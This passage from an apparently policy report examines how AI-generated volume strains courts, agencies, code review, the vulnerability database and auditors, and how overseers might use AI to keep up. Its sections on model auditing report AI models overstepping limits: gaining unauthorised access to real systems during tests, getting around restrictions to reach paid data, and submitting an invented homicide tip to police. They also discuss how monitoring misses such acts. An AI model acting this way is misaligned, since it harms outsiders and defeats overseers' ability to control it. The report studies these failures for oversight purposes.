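By March 2026 the CFPB was putting more of the blame on AI, which it said helped "bad actors" to flood the system. In 2025 companies returned about 470,000 complaints as suspected fraud, around 8% of those the agency sent them. These figures are hard to interpret because a single credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of the returns. That bureau may attract more fraud than its competitors, or it may be quicker to label complaints as suspected fraud.

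WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that the CFPB's workforce was shrinking as complaints doubled. The agency coped because companies do most of the work on complaints. It forwards 97% of the complaints it sends to companies within a day. The credit bureaus were slower, and by mid-2025 all three took more than 50 days on average to respond, close to the 60-day limit.

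In June 2026 the CFPB announced that it would count a complaint as backlogged only after more than 30 days of waiting. The change may help staff find the oldest cases, but it also shrinks the reported backlog without resolving any complaints.

### Comments that anyone can write

American agencies must also handle public comments on the rules they propose, under a procedure called notice and comment. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its repeal of "net neutrality" rules, which had barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

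Two sources produced most of the fake comments. Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* attributes about 8.5 million to a campaign paid for by the broadband industry, which wanted net neutrality repealed, and 7.7 million to a 19-year-old student. According to CircleID's *Millions of Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC Were Fake* (2021), the industry's contractors were supposed to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but impersonated millions of Americans instead.

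All of this happened five years before ChatGPT, so mass fabrication does not depend on AI. Staff can group a million copies of one letter and read it once, but a campaign can now use AI to make each letter different.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 recent surges in submissions that officials or other credible sources attributed to AI. One was in a public consultation on Japan's national energy plan, where comments became more numerous and more complex. The authorities blocked some submissions by internet address and dismissed responses in batches. In Germany, some social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Some letters to these courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

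In most of the 84 cases, ordinary people seem to have written text with a chatbot and submitted it themselves. A few were organised campaigns, such as mass requests for government records or mass challenges to voters' registrations. Only 25 of the cases have figures on volume over time, and Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused any of the surges. They judge the strain so far to be moderate.

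Comments that are easy to produce with AI may do more damage by making good ones harder to recognise. A detailed, expert comment used to take money or knowledge to write, so agencies could infer from its polish that the sender had a stake in the issue and probably something useful to say. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, argues that AI removes this signal. He compares the result to the economist George Akerlof's market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling and the average quality of the cars on sale falls. Similarly, if agencies start to discount every polished comment, people with real knowledge have less reason to write one.

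Suppose an agency has 1,000 hours to read comments, and each comment takes an hour. It receives 1,000 that look expert, 800 of them from people who know the subject. If AI added 3,000 more that looked just as good but contained nothing useful, and the agency read them all in random order, it would get through about 200 informed comments instead of 800.

An agency has protections that a used-car buyer lacks. It can check a comment's claims, and it cannot safely discount every comment, because a court may strike down its rule if it ignored a significant one. But these protections add to the agency's work, because checking takes time. Broughel offers no data on whether experts have stopped commenting. The closest evidence is from the courts, where complaints with signs of AI contained more citations but still fared worse.

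### A cap on scientific papers

Moderators at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, have a similar problem, although arXiv is not a public authority. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported in November.

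That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with the roughly 3% a month needed to double in two years. One month is little evidence, and submissions might have risen further without the cap. But a cap of two affects only people who would otherwise have submitted at least three papers. It does nothing about thousands of researchers who each write one more paper than before, and members of a research group may be able to avoid the cap by taking turns submitting.

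### People who could not get in before

Some of the extra work comes from requests that people were always entitled to make but found too difficult. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4% of the free-form complaints flagged for AI text came from plaintiffs who had not appeared before, compared with 70.2% of the others. So AI is not just helping a few habitual litigants sue more often. Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI-written text in complaints from less educated areas than in those from more educated areas (19.9% against 17.4%), but less in complaints from rural areas than in those from cities.

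Many complaints to the CFPB led to some form of relief. The three credit bureaus reported closing 2.1 million complaints with "non-monetary relief" in 2025, typically a change to someone's record, up from 1.3 million in 2024. The companies define relief differently, and some credit repair firms dispute accurate information, so not every change corrected a real error. Still, with hundreds of thousands more complaints ending in relief, at least some of the complaints had merit.

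It is harder to say whether people gained much in court. Levy said in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that self-represented litigants still very rarely won. But if their chance of winning stays the same, 55% more cases should also mean about 55% more wins.

The new plaintiffs do not seem to be mainly the poorest. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who got their court fees waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, although their number rose by about 31% because there were so many more plaintiffs.

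Georgetown Law objects to describing these people as a burden on the courts, since many have no other way to get justice. That is a fair reason not to blame them, but courts still need as many hours to handle their claims, because a judge may spend longer on a good claim than on one that is easy to dismiss.

### Whom the limits shut out

The quickest way to reduce submissions is to make them harder to send, and governments did this in 14 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Different obstacles stop very different senders.

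Fees are the bluntest way to limit submissions. Australia has considered bringing back charges for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-generated ones. A charge deters people who are merely curious, but it also deters people who cannot afford it and may have little effect on a well-funded campaign. It may not reduce the load much when a lot is at stake. The American federal courts charge $405 to open a case, but self-represented filings rose anyway. Waivers protect people who cannot pay, but someone has to process the requests for them.

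Identity checks would have been much more useful against the net neutrality comments, because a few senders posed as millions of people. The CFPB now requires people creating an online account to verify an email address and a mobile phone number. This is a small obstacle for most people but a larger one for those who have no phone of their own or who rely on a relative to complain for them. Blocking internet addresses, as Japan did, needs less preparation but can shut out innocent people who share a connection with the sender.

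The CFPB also tells people to dispute an error with the credit bureau first and then, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*, to wait 45 days before complaining to the agency. Companies had asked for changes of this kind. The National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for consumers, objects in *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* that the new notices make people agree to onerous statements before they can complain about anything, even a mortgage. The wait is more likely to make a person with one wrong entry give up than a credit repair firm, which can set a reminder for day 46.

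Automatic filters can make the same mistake. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that the CFPB is concerned about credit bureau software that rejects batches of complaints with shared phrases. People who ask ChatGPT for a simple complaint letter may get similar wording and be mistaken for a campaign, while a real campaign can ask it for a thousand different versions.

Standard forms probably exclude the fewest people. They tell an inexperienced person what to include, and they limit padding. Among court complaints on standard forms, those with signs of AI had fewer citations than the others, whereas among free-form complaints they had more. A form with limited space would also have prevented the 4,000-page letters to German courts, unlike a cap on the number of submissions. But forms do little to limit how many people apply, and they need some free space for unusual cases.

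Dutch companies drove a surge in objections to property tax valuations by filing them on behalf of owners. The government then stopped these companies from collecting fees on certain requests. Owners could still object themselves.

None of these measures works well when the extra submissions come from many people with one real grievance each, which seems to be the case for much of the growth in American courts. Federal courts cannot refuse such cases in bulk, and only Congress can create more permanent judgeships. Software that sorts filings might save some time, but a judge still has to decide whether each claim can go ahead.

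## Can regulators and auditors inspect software and AI models made with AI?

Software is harder to inspect than a legal complaint written by a chatbot, which a judge can at least read. Inspectors usually depend on the engineers who made the software to explain it, but AI now writes much of the code and people review a smaller share of it. AI models are even harder to inspect because their own developers cannot fully explain them. Regulators can learn a lot by testing models and reading developers' records, but so far they have had few staff, unfinished standards and little legal power to demand access.

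### Who still reads the code?

Software teams usually have a second programmer review each change before it goes into the product. Regulators rarely read code themselves, so they rely on this review much as the FAA relied on Boeing's employees.

In June 2025, a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Part of that rise occurred across all developers at once, and AI may not explain all of it. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI.

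The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, although the share that developers later reversed did not rise. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to about 84%. The company as a whole was producing 3.1 times as many changes with 1.5 times as many reviewers. For every 1,000 changes before the push, about 110 had no human review. By the end there were 3,100 changes in their place, and about 990 had no human review. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

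Reversals are a weak test of review because someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it. He and colleagues also found no sign that developers had to fix AI-written changes within two weeks of adding them. That makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but it is little evidence about security flaws or code that becomes hard to maintain, which can take years to cause trouble.

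Reviewers who approve a change without comment may still have read it carefully, perhaps with AI's help. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their review. Reviewers at the company also didn't approve AI-written code more readily. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to pass. The share of changes that people reviewed fell for all code, not just code labelled as AI-written.

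Some AI developers have a similar problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes, but the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, so these contributors were lightly reviewed even before such agents were in use.

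Regulators mostly see finished releases, and the number of releases has grown much more slowly than the amount of coding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers and found that successive AI tools had together raised coding activity by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. If all the extra work ended up in releases, inspectors would have 30% more releases to check, and each would contain on average about 2.2 times as many changes as before (2.8/1.3). In practice, developers may throw some of the extra code away.

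Demirer and colleagues attribute the slower growth in releases to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. In a standard formula with that elasticity, if AI effort *A* and human effort *H* matter equally, output is (½*A*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>. Starting with both at 1, unlimited AI would raise output by only 26% unless people also did more. The bottleneck could equally be careful review or deciding what to build, so the study does not show how closely anyone checked the code.

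Less human review makes it harder to question a company about its product. Boeing's chief engineer on the 737 MAX misunderstood MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, but other employees knew how it worked. If AI writes a piece of software and nobody reads it, an inspector may find no one at the company who can explain it.

### The database that stopped analysing every flaw

Security flaws that reviewers miss may end up in the National Vulnerability Database, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. Researchers and software makers report flaws to a public list, and NIST's analysts add details such as each flaw's severity and the product versions it affects. Organisations feed this information into software that helps them decide which flaws to fix first.

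The backlog in the National Vulnerability Database began when a contract ended in February 2024. NIST had known since July 2022 that the contractor would not be eligible for renewal, but had no replacement ready. At about the same time, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, stopped providing roughly half of the database's funding. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), NIST did not have a fully trained team again until November 2024. NIST had promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024, which would have required analysing 6,200 flaws a month. The inspector general estimated that a fully trained team working on nothing else could have analysed 5,300. The backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

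The number of reported flaws then grew faster than the analysts' output. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year (NIST, 2026), but about 48,000 were published. In May 2026 the inspector general expected that year's total to pass 60,000. By mid-November the total had reached about 100,000, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). At its 2025 pace, NIST could have analysed little more than a third of those flaws.

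A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck thinks that people searching for flaws with AI account for most of the surge. These searches can uncover old flaws as well as new ones, so the surge doesn't mean that software has become twice as bad, and owners can repair a flaw once they know about it. According to VulnCheck, attackers consistently exploit about 1.4% of published flaws. At that rate, 100,000 published flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers exploit, compared with about 670 in 2025, and someone has to pick those out from the rest.

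In April 2026 NIST gave up trying to analyse everything. It now puts certain flaws first, such as those that attackers are known to exploit, and lists the rest as "lowest priority", with no date for analysis. It also stopped three kinds of routine work:

- It no longer gives a flaw its own severity score if whoever submitted the flaw has already scored it.
- It reanalyses a revised entry only if it knows that the revision materially affects its analysis.
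- It moved the backlog of flaws published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that month, "Our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). As with the English audit deadlines, much of the backlog disappeared without anyone doing the work. But NIST at least did this triage in public, and users can see which flaws have no analysis and ask for one by email.

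Dropping the duplicate severity scores probably did little harm, because a second score is so unreliable. The inspector general had two specialists score each of 69 flaws, and their scores matched exactly for only eight. NIST had argued that submitters, who include the software's own makers, might be biased, but it gave the inspector general no evidence of this. The lists of affected products are harder to replace, because CISA stopped compiling them in December 2024 and NIST is now the only federal source. Without them, an organisation's software may not detect that a flaw affects its systems.

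NIST had not always analysed the most urgent flaws first. The inspector general allowed it one weekday to analyse each of 226 flaws that attackers were known to be using, and judged the analysis late for 34% of them. NIST has since begun building an AI system to help its analysts, according to its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026). It also took public comments until 13 October on how to modernise the database.

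### What an auditor can learn about a model

Auditors of an AI model may be given access only to its outputs, or also to the developer's documents and staff, or even to the model's internal workings.

An auditor who can see only a model's outputs has to write prompts and study the responses. One dangerous response proves that the model can produce it, but a series of safe responses is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, an auditor who does 43 runs has about a 4% chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance.

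In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American developer Anthropic, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which it no longer does as standard.

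The model in that test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases. An auditor with access only to the public product could not have told whether a safe response came from the model or from a filter around it. This matters if someone later gets past the filter.

Documents and interviews can show what a developer knew, which tests it ran and whether it followed its own rules. They can also expose mistakes in the developer's own checks. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each session. A month later, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, it found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*,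 2026).

The deepest access includes the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds, and the calculations it performs as it runs. An auditor with the weights can confirm that the model under test is the one the developer has released, and can retrain a copy to see whether an ability the developer tried to remove comes back easily. It is much harder to work out from the calculations why a model gave a particular answer, because the methods for interpreting them are still incomplete. As with NASA's search of Toyota's code, an inspection that found no problem would not prove that the model had none.

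### Few inspectors and late standards

Overseers can fail even when they don't need access to a model's workings. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that screen job applicants with automated tools to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary. The audit's main calculation compares selection rates. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75. The auditor can calculate this from the tool's results without knowing how the software works.

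In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The responsible city department had found one potential violation among 32 companies. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance.

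Some of the 17 cases might turn out to be lawful. But the state's auditors found them at companies the city had already reviewed, so more staff using the city's methods would probably have missed most of them too. According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a more basic difficulty is that the department struggled to spot violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI, and applicants often cannot tell whether an employer uses it.

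The city agreed to most of the audit's 13 recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. But it has a similar difficulty with its own software. City & State (2026) reports that, in another audit, the state criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

The EU's AI Act is far broader. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, it requires that people be able to monitor the system and to detect and deal with anomalies. Naito points out that this presupposes those people can scrutinise what they approve. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The European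 Parliament and national governments have since backed those dates. The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and without a standard an auditor and a developer can disagree about what that means.

Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are further along. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their developers, and the Act lets it demand access to a model, including its source code, for evaluation. In law, that is deeper access than most auditors get. But the Commission's AI Office had only about 125 staff in 2025, who also work on other AI policy. National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, but many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them.

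Britain and the United States have relied more on government institutes that test models. The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. That is not much more than the roughly $7.6 million that NIST's vulnerability database received in 2023. The British and American figures aren't directly comparable, because the first was start-up money and the second covered a single year. Both institutes began by testing models under voluntary agreements and had no legal power to demand access, so they could see only what developers agreed to show them.

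### A false tip to the police

A developer has every kind of access to its own models but can still take months to notice what one of them has done. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions barred the model from opening or logging in to accounts, buying things, giving personal details or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

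On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through its form. It wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police site marked the message as spam, and nobody investigated it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

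Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip without naming the police force. It also describes other cases, such as models getting around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. The company considers the harm minimal, which seems right for the tip. The delay is more worrying. Anyone who read the transcript could have seen the problem, so the delay came from a lack of capacity to review transcripts rather than a lack of understanding.

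The number of transcripts helps explain such delays. After the incidents during its security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 working years. An outside auditor with full access would have to select just as drastically and might select for the wrong thing, since a search for hacking could easily miss a politely worded message to the police.

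Anthropic has suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident its monitoring can catch such behaviour. The suspension protects outsiders sooner than better monitoring would, but makes the tests less realistic.

### Can regulators judge AI by its results, as with medicines?

One reply is that regulators do not need to understand how a product works to judge it. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although scientists still do not fully know how it works. Medicines regulators need trial evidence that a drug helps patients and that its side effects are acceptable. By the same reasoning, regulators could test what AI systems do and leave researchers to explain how they work.

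Testing outputs works for many AI systems. The impact ratio can show that a hiring tool favours men even if nobody knows why, and the FDA can check a fixed scan-reading algorithm's output against patients' diagnoses. In both examples, the test cases can resemble those in real use, the system can stay the same after testing, and errors are common enough to count.

Testing works badly for rare disasters. If a model fails in none of *n* test runs, an auditor can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After a million clean runs, the model could still fail three times per million uses, or 30 times a day if it is used ten million times a day. That rate is tolerable for wrong restaurant recommendations but not for help with a weapon. Software testing has a similar weakness, because attackers look for inputs that the testers never tried.

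General-purpose models also have no equivalent of a drug's named disease and fixed dose. Naito contrasts them with a thermometer, whose reading is always a temperature. Someone checking a model's output must first determine whether a passage is a fact, an inference or an opinion, because each needs a different check. A regulator can test a model thoroughly as a tutor and still learn little about how it will behave with access to a company's computers.

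Unlike a medicine, a model can also respond to information about its own trial, because its behaviour depends on what it has been told. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to real systems. Claude might or might not have acted more cautiously if it had known the truth. Either way, an auditor cannot assume that a model will behave in use as it did in a test.

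Medicines regulators review trial results, but they also inspect factories, check the records behind a trial and require companies to report side effects after a drug goes on sale. The comparison with medicines therefore also supports giving AI auditors access to records and staff, and requiring developers to report incidents. A duty to report would have helped the Philadelphia police only after Anthropic had noticed the tip, so regulators would also need to check how well developers monitor their own models.

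## How far can overseers rely on AI to keep up?

AI can already search laws and records much faster than people, and sometimes more completely. It can also help overseers choose which cases to examine, but people still have to examine them, and that work grows with the number of filings. Software can take over the whole check only when a rule is precise enough to need no interpretation. The little evidence available suggests that AI is not yet a good substitute for experts on questions of judgement.

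### Finding every rule on a subject

In 1982 the US Justice Department tried to count federal crimes. After two years, its lawyers could only guess that there were about 3,000. A more thorough count in 2019 relied on a search of the US Code for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned", which misses any crime that Congress worded differently.

Researchers at Stanford University built an AI system for searches like this called STARA, the Statutory Research Assistant, which Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) describe in *What Is the Law?*. Software splits a legal code into passages of about 1,000 words and adds the context needed to understand each one alone, such as definitions from elsewhere in the code. The user describes what to look for, and a language model turns the description into detailed criteria. A broad keyword filter usually removes passages that are unlikely to matter.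 The model then reads each remaining passage, decides whether it meets the criteria and gives its reasons.

The researchers tested STARA on three subjects for which people had already made lists:

| Search | Items already listed | New items | Share of listed items that STARA found | Share of sampled results that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections creating federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 99.8% | 98% |
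| Sections requiring reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 99.5% | 96% |
| San Francisco city commissions | 111 | 33 | 100% | 94% |

The last column comes from only 50 results per search. The share of listed items found may also overstate STARA's performance. People often compile such lists by keyword search, and STARA filters by keyword too, so both could miss the same oddly worded provisions. Describing a provision was harder than finding it, and STARA gave the offence, its severity and its penalty completely and correctly for 76% of the federal crimes sampled.

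Most of its accuracy came from the added context and instructions. Without them, only 58% of the passages the same model flagged actually created crimes. General research tools from early 2025 did far worse at finding the listed crimes, with the best finding 14%. A specialised tool from the legal publisher Westlaw invented 121 provisions.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested STARA on a harder task. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months on each annual comparison of the states' unemployment insurance laws. The researchers turned the lawyers' findings into 1,647 yes-or-no questions. STARA's answers matched the lawyers' 83% of the time, compared with 58% for Westlaw's tool and 64% for one from its competitor LexisNexis. But 135 of the 181 provisions that STARA seemed to have reported wrongly were real, and the lawyers had missed them.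 Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers did not check the commercial tools' answers as thoroughly, and some of the researchers had helped to build STARA, so its original 83% is the fairer figure to compare with the commercial tools' scores.

STARA's omissions are harder to catch than its false positives, because only the false positives come with a citation that a reviewer can look up. STARA missed 69 provisions, some because its keyword filter had removed the relevant text and others because a state had put the rule in a regulation instead of a statute. According to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system can now search federal regulations as well as federal and state statutes, though it is still in a closed trial.

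### What San Francisco did with the results

Two San Francisco employees also searched part of the city's code by hand for its commissions. In about two hours, one found 60% of the known bodies in that part and the other found 86%. Surani and colleagues estimate that a full manual search would have taken a person at least eight hours, while STARA took 20 minutes.

The city also used STARA for its ordinance to delete or merge 174 reporting requirements. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025), STARA found 528 requirements, compared with roughly 177 in 2000, and 488 of the 528 were open to amendment.

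The city attorney announced the ordinance in June 2025, and the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, adopted it 13 months later. By then it was 362 pages long. Mission Local (2026) reported that the board's clerk and one of her staff could not always tell what it was changing, and the official summary left out some changes. One supervisor, Myrna Melgar, entered the text into the chatbot Claude. She agreed with most of it but picked out some changes that needed more thought, including one on tracking whether women earn the same as men.

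The delay helped somewhat, because amendments restored reports on sexual harassment and domestic violence. The ordinance still cut audits of the city's surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years, according to Mission Local (2026), and Melgar and three others voted against it. The clerk said she would send back overly complex proposals to be split up, the San Francisco Public Press reported. AI had made the search quick, but people still had to decide which reports mattered, which was harder with so many changes in one document.

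### Five million pages of old deeds

Property records in Santa Clara County, California, suited an AI search even better. Many deeds from the first half of the twentieth century contain racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a home. The Supreme Court made these clauses unenforceable in 1948, but they stayed in the records. A 2021 California law requires every county to find and redact them.

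In a pilot, two county employees read 89,000 pages and found about 400 covenants. At a minute a page, one person working full time would need more than 40 years to read the 5.2 million pages most likely to contain them. In *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, Surani, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model to find the covenants. It processed the pages in six days, for $258 of computing, and found about 7,500 deeds with covenants.

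A keyword search for racial covenants produces false matches because "white" can also be a surname or part of a street name. In the researchers' tests, the keyword search wrongly flagged 28.9% of the pages without covenants. The AI model wrongly flagged none of them and found 99% of the covenants. County lawyers review each clause before it is redacted.

Mistakes also do little harm here. A lawyer can dismiss a false alarm after reading one highlighted passage, and a covenant that the model misses has no legal force anyway. An overseer searching aircraft designs for dangerous faults would have to worry much more about the 1% that a model misses.

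### Choosing which cases to examine

Supervisory technology is software that regulators use to collect, search and analyse information. Much of it helps them decide where to look. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 filings a year, of which 1,000 are faulty. An AI screen catches 90% of the faulty filings but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Staff then have to read 900 faulty filings and 4,950 sound ones, and they don't read the 100 faulty filings that the screen missed.

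This is a large improvement over reading 5,850 filings at random, which would catch only about 59 faults. But if the agency receives ten times as many filings and nothing else changes, staff have 58,500 to read and 1,000 faults get through. Even a screen with no false alarms would flag 9,000 faulty filings, more than staff had to read before.

The screen therefore works like a large one-off increase in staff, cutting the reading about 17-fold. At the 30% annual growth that Naito uses as an illustration, an office that could only just read everything would have almost eleven years before it was overloaded, compared with 2.6 years if it doubled its staff. However, one fault in ten would get through.

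Few agencies know their own figures for a calculation like this. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) examined the AI models that help the US tax agency, the IRS, choose audits. One model learns how the entries on individual tax returns usually relate to one another and suggests up to three issues for an auditor to look at. It replaced manual sorting, so the IRS could move 14 employees to audits. The IRS estimates that this move could add $26.1 million a year in tax assessments. That estimate reflects the extra auditors, so it doesn't show that the model chooses better than people did.

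A pilot of another model, for choosing which individual returns to audit, suggested that it would yield more tax per hour of auditing but also more audits that changed nothing. Both can happen if a model finds a few very large errors among many false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the IRS minds auditing people who have done nothing wrong. The agency had not decided whether to use the model.

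The IRS had no audit results for the models that select companies and large partnerships for audit. These models look for unusual returns, which may be correct, so the agency needs completed audits to learn which unusual features point to errors. Such audits often take more than a year. The IRS had tested some models on past audits before using them, but TIGTA found that the agency had no adequate way to tell whether the models did better in practice than the methods they replaced.

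Staff cuts have made it harder for the IRS to rely on AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 126 uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from ten reported in 2022, although 77 were still in development. In the first five months of 2025, the IRS's research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. One official said the IRS might not deploy a model that ranks returns for audit, because the agency may no longer have the staff to do the audits. Fewer audits also produce fewer results for improving the models.

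Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) will have to be more selective because its workload is about to grow. It regulates about 35,500 firms and is preparing to take over anti-money-laundering supervision of around 60,000 more businesses from some two dozen professional bodies. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the FCA plans to use generative AI to sort the information firms send it and speed up authorisations. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in June that it was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in wholesale markets, drawing on a billion rows of data a day.

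If an agent flagged just one row in a million, staff would get 1,000 alerts a day. The agents would therefore also have to do some of the investigating, and the FCA would need to know how often they wrongly closed a case. Davis reported in December that other agencies have also begun to use AI to monitor exposures and communication in financial markets (*Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, 2026).

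### Rules that a computer can check

An executable rule is a legal requirement written so precisely that a computer can test whether someone has met it. For example, a bank may have to check the parties to every payment against a list of people under sanctions. Software can do this and block any payment with a match. Ten times as many payments would need more computing but hardly any more inspectors, unless the number of disputed matches also grew.

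*Unsnarling the Red Tape*, a report for the Computing Research Association (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026), recommends this approach for rules that depend on measurable facts and always produce the same result from the same facts. Researchers wrote parts of the British Nationality Act as logical rules as early as 1986. More recently, the company Symbium has encoded some of California's permit rules for home solar panels.

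Executable rules could also protect privacy. With a technique called a zero-knowledge proof, a bank could prove to a regulator that none of its customers appear on a sanctions list without revealing who those customers are. The regulator would then have fewer sensitive records to store.

Someone still has to translate the law into code. A bank, for example, may have to screen all transactions, using a simpler procedure for low-risk customers below some threshold but a stricter one if the payment involves a high-risk country. If a programmer puts those exceptions in the wrong order, the software will consistently apply the wrong rule. Chaudhri and colleagues want the ordinary legal text to remain the authority, with experts checking the code against it. They also point out that few public collections of such code exist, so firms repeat one another's work.

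Some laws cannot be translated faithfully into code. Utah's supreme court once found a provision "entirely inoperable" because its commands contradicted each other. Trying to write it as code before it passed might have exposed the contradiction.

Overseers also have to check facts about the physical world, which AI can't always do. Software can compare a factory's reported emissions with the legal maximum, but it can't tell whether the factory measured them honestly, so an inspector may still have to visit with a meter.

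### Why law has no proof checker

Mathematics shows how far mechanical checking can go. Lean is a computer language in which people or AI systems can write proofs for software to check. One simple proof shows that the square of an even number is even. Any even number can be written as 2*k*, where *k* is a whole number, and its square is 4*k*², or 2 × 2*k*², which is also even. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier results, regardless of the proof's length or its author's reputation.

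In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A day later, the proof had been formalized in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Human referees can spend months on a long proof. With a checker like Lean, an overseer can accept work from a much more capable system without following how the system found the answer.

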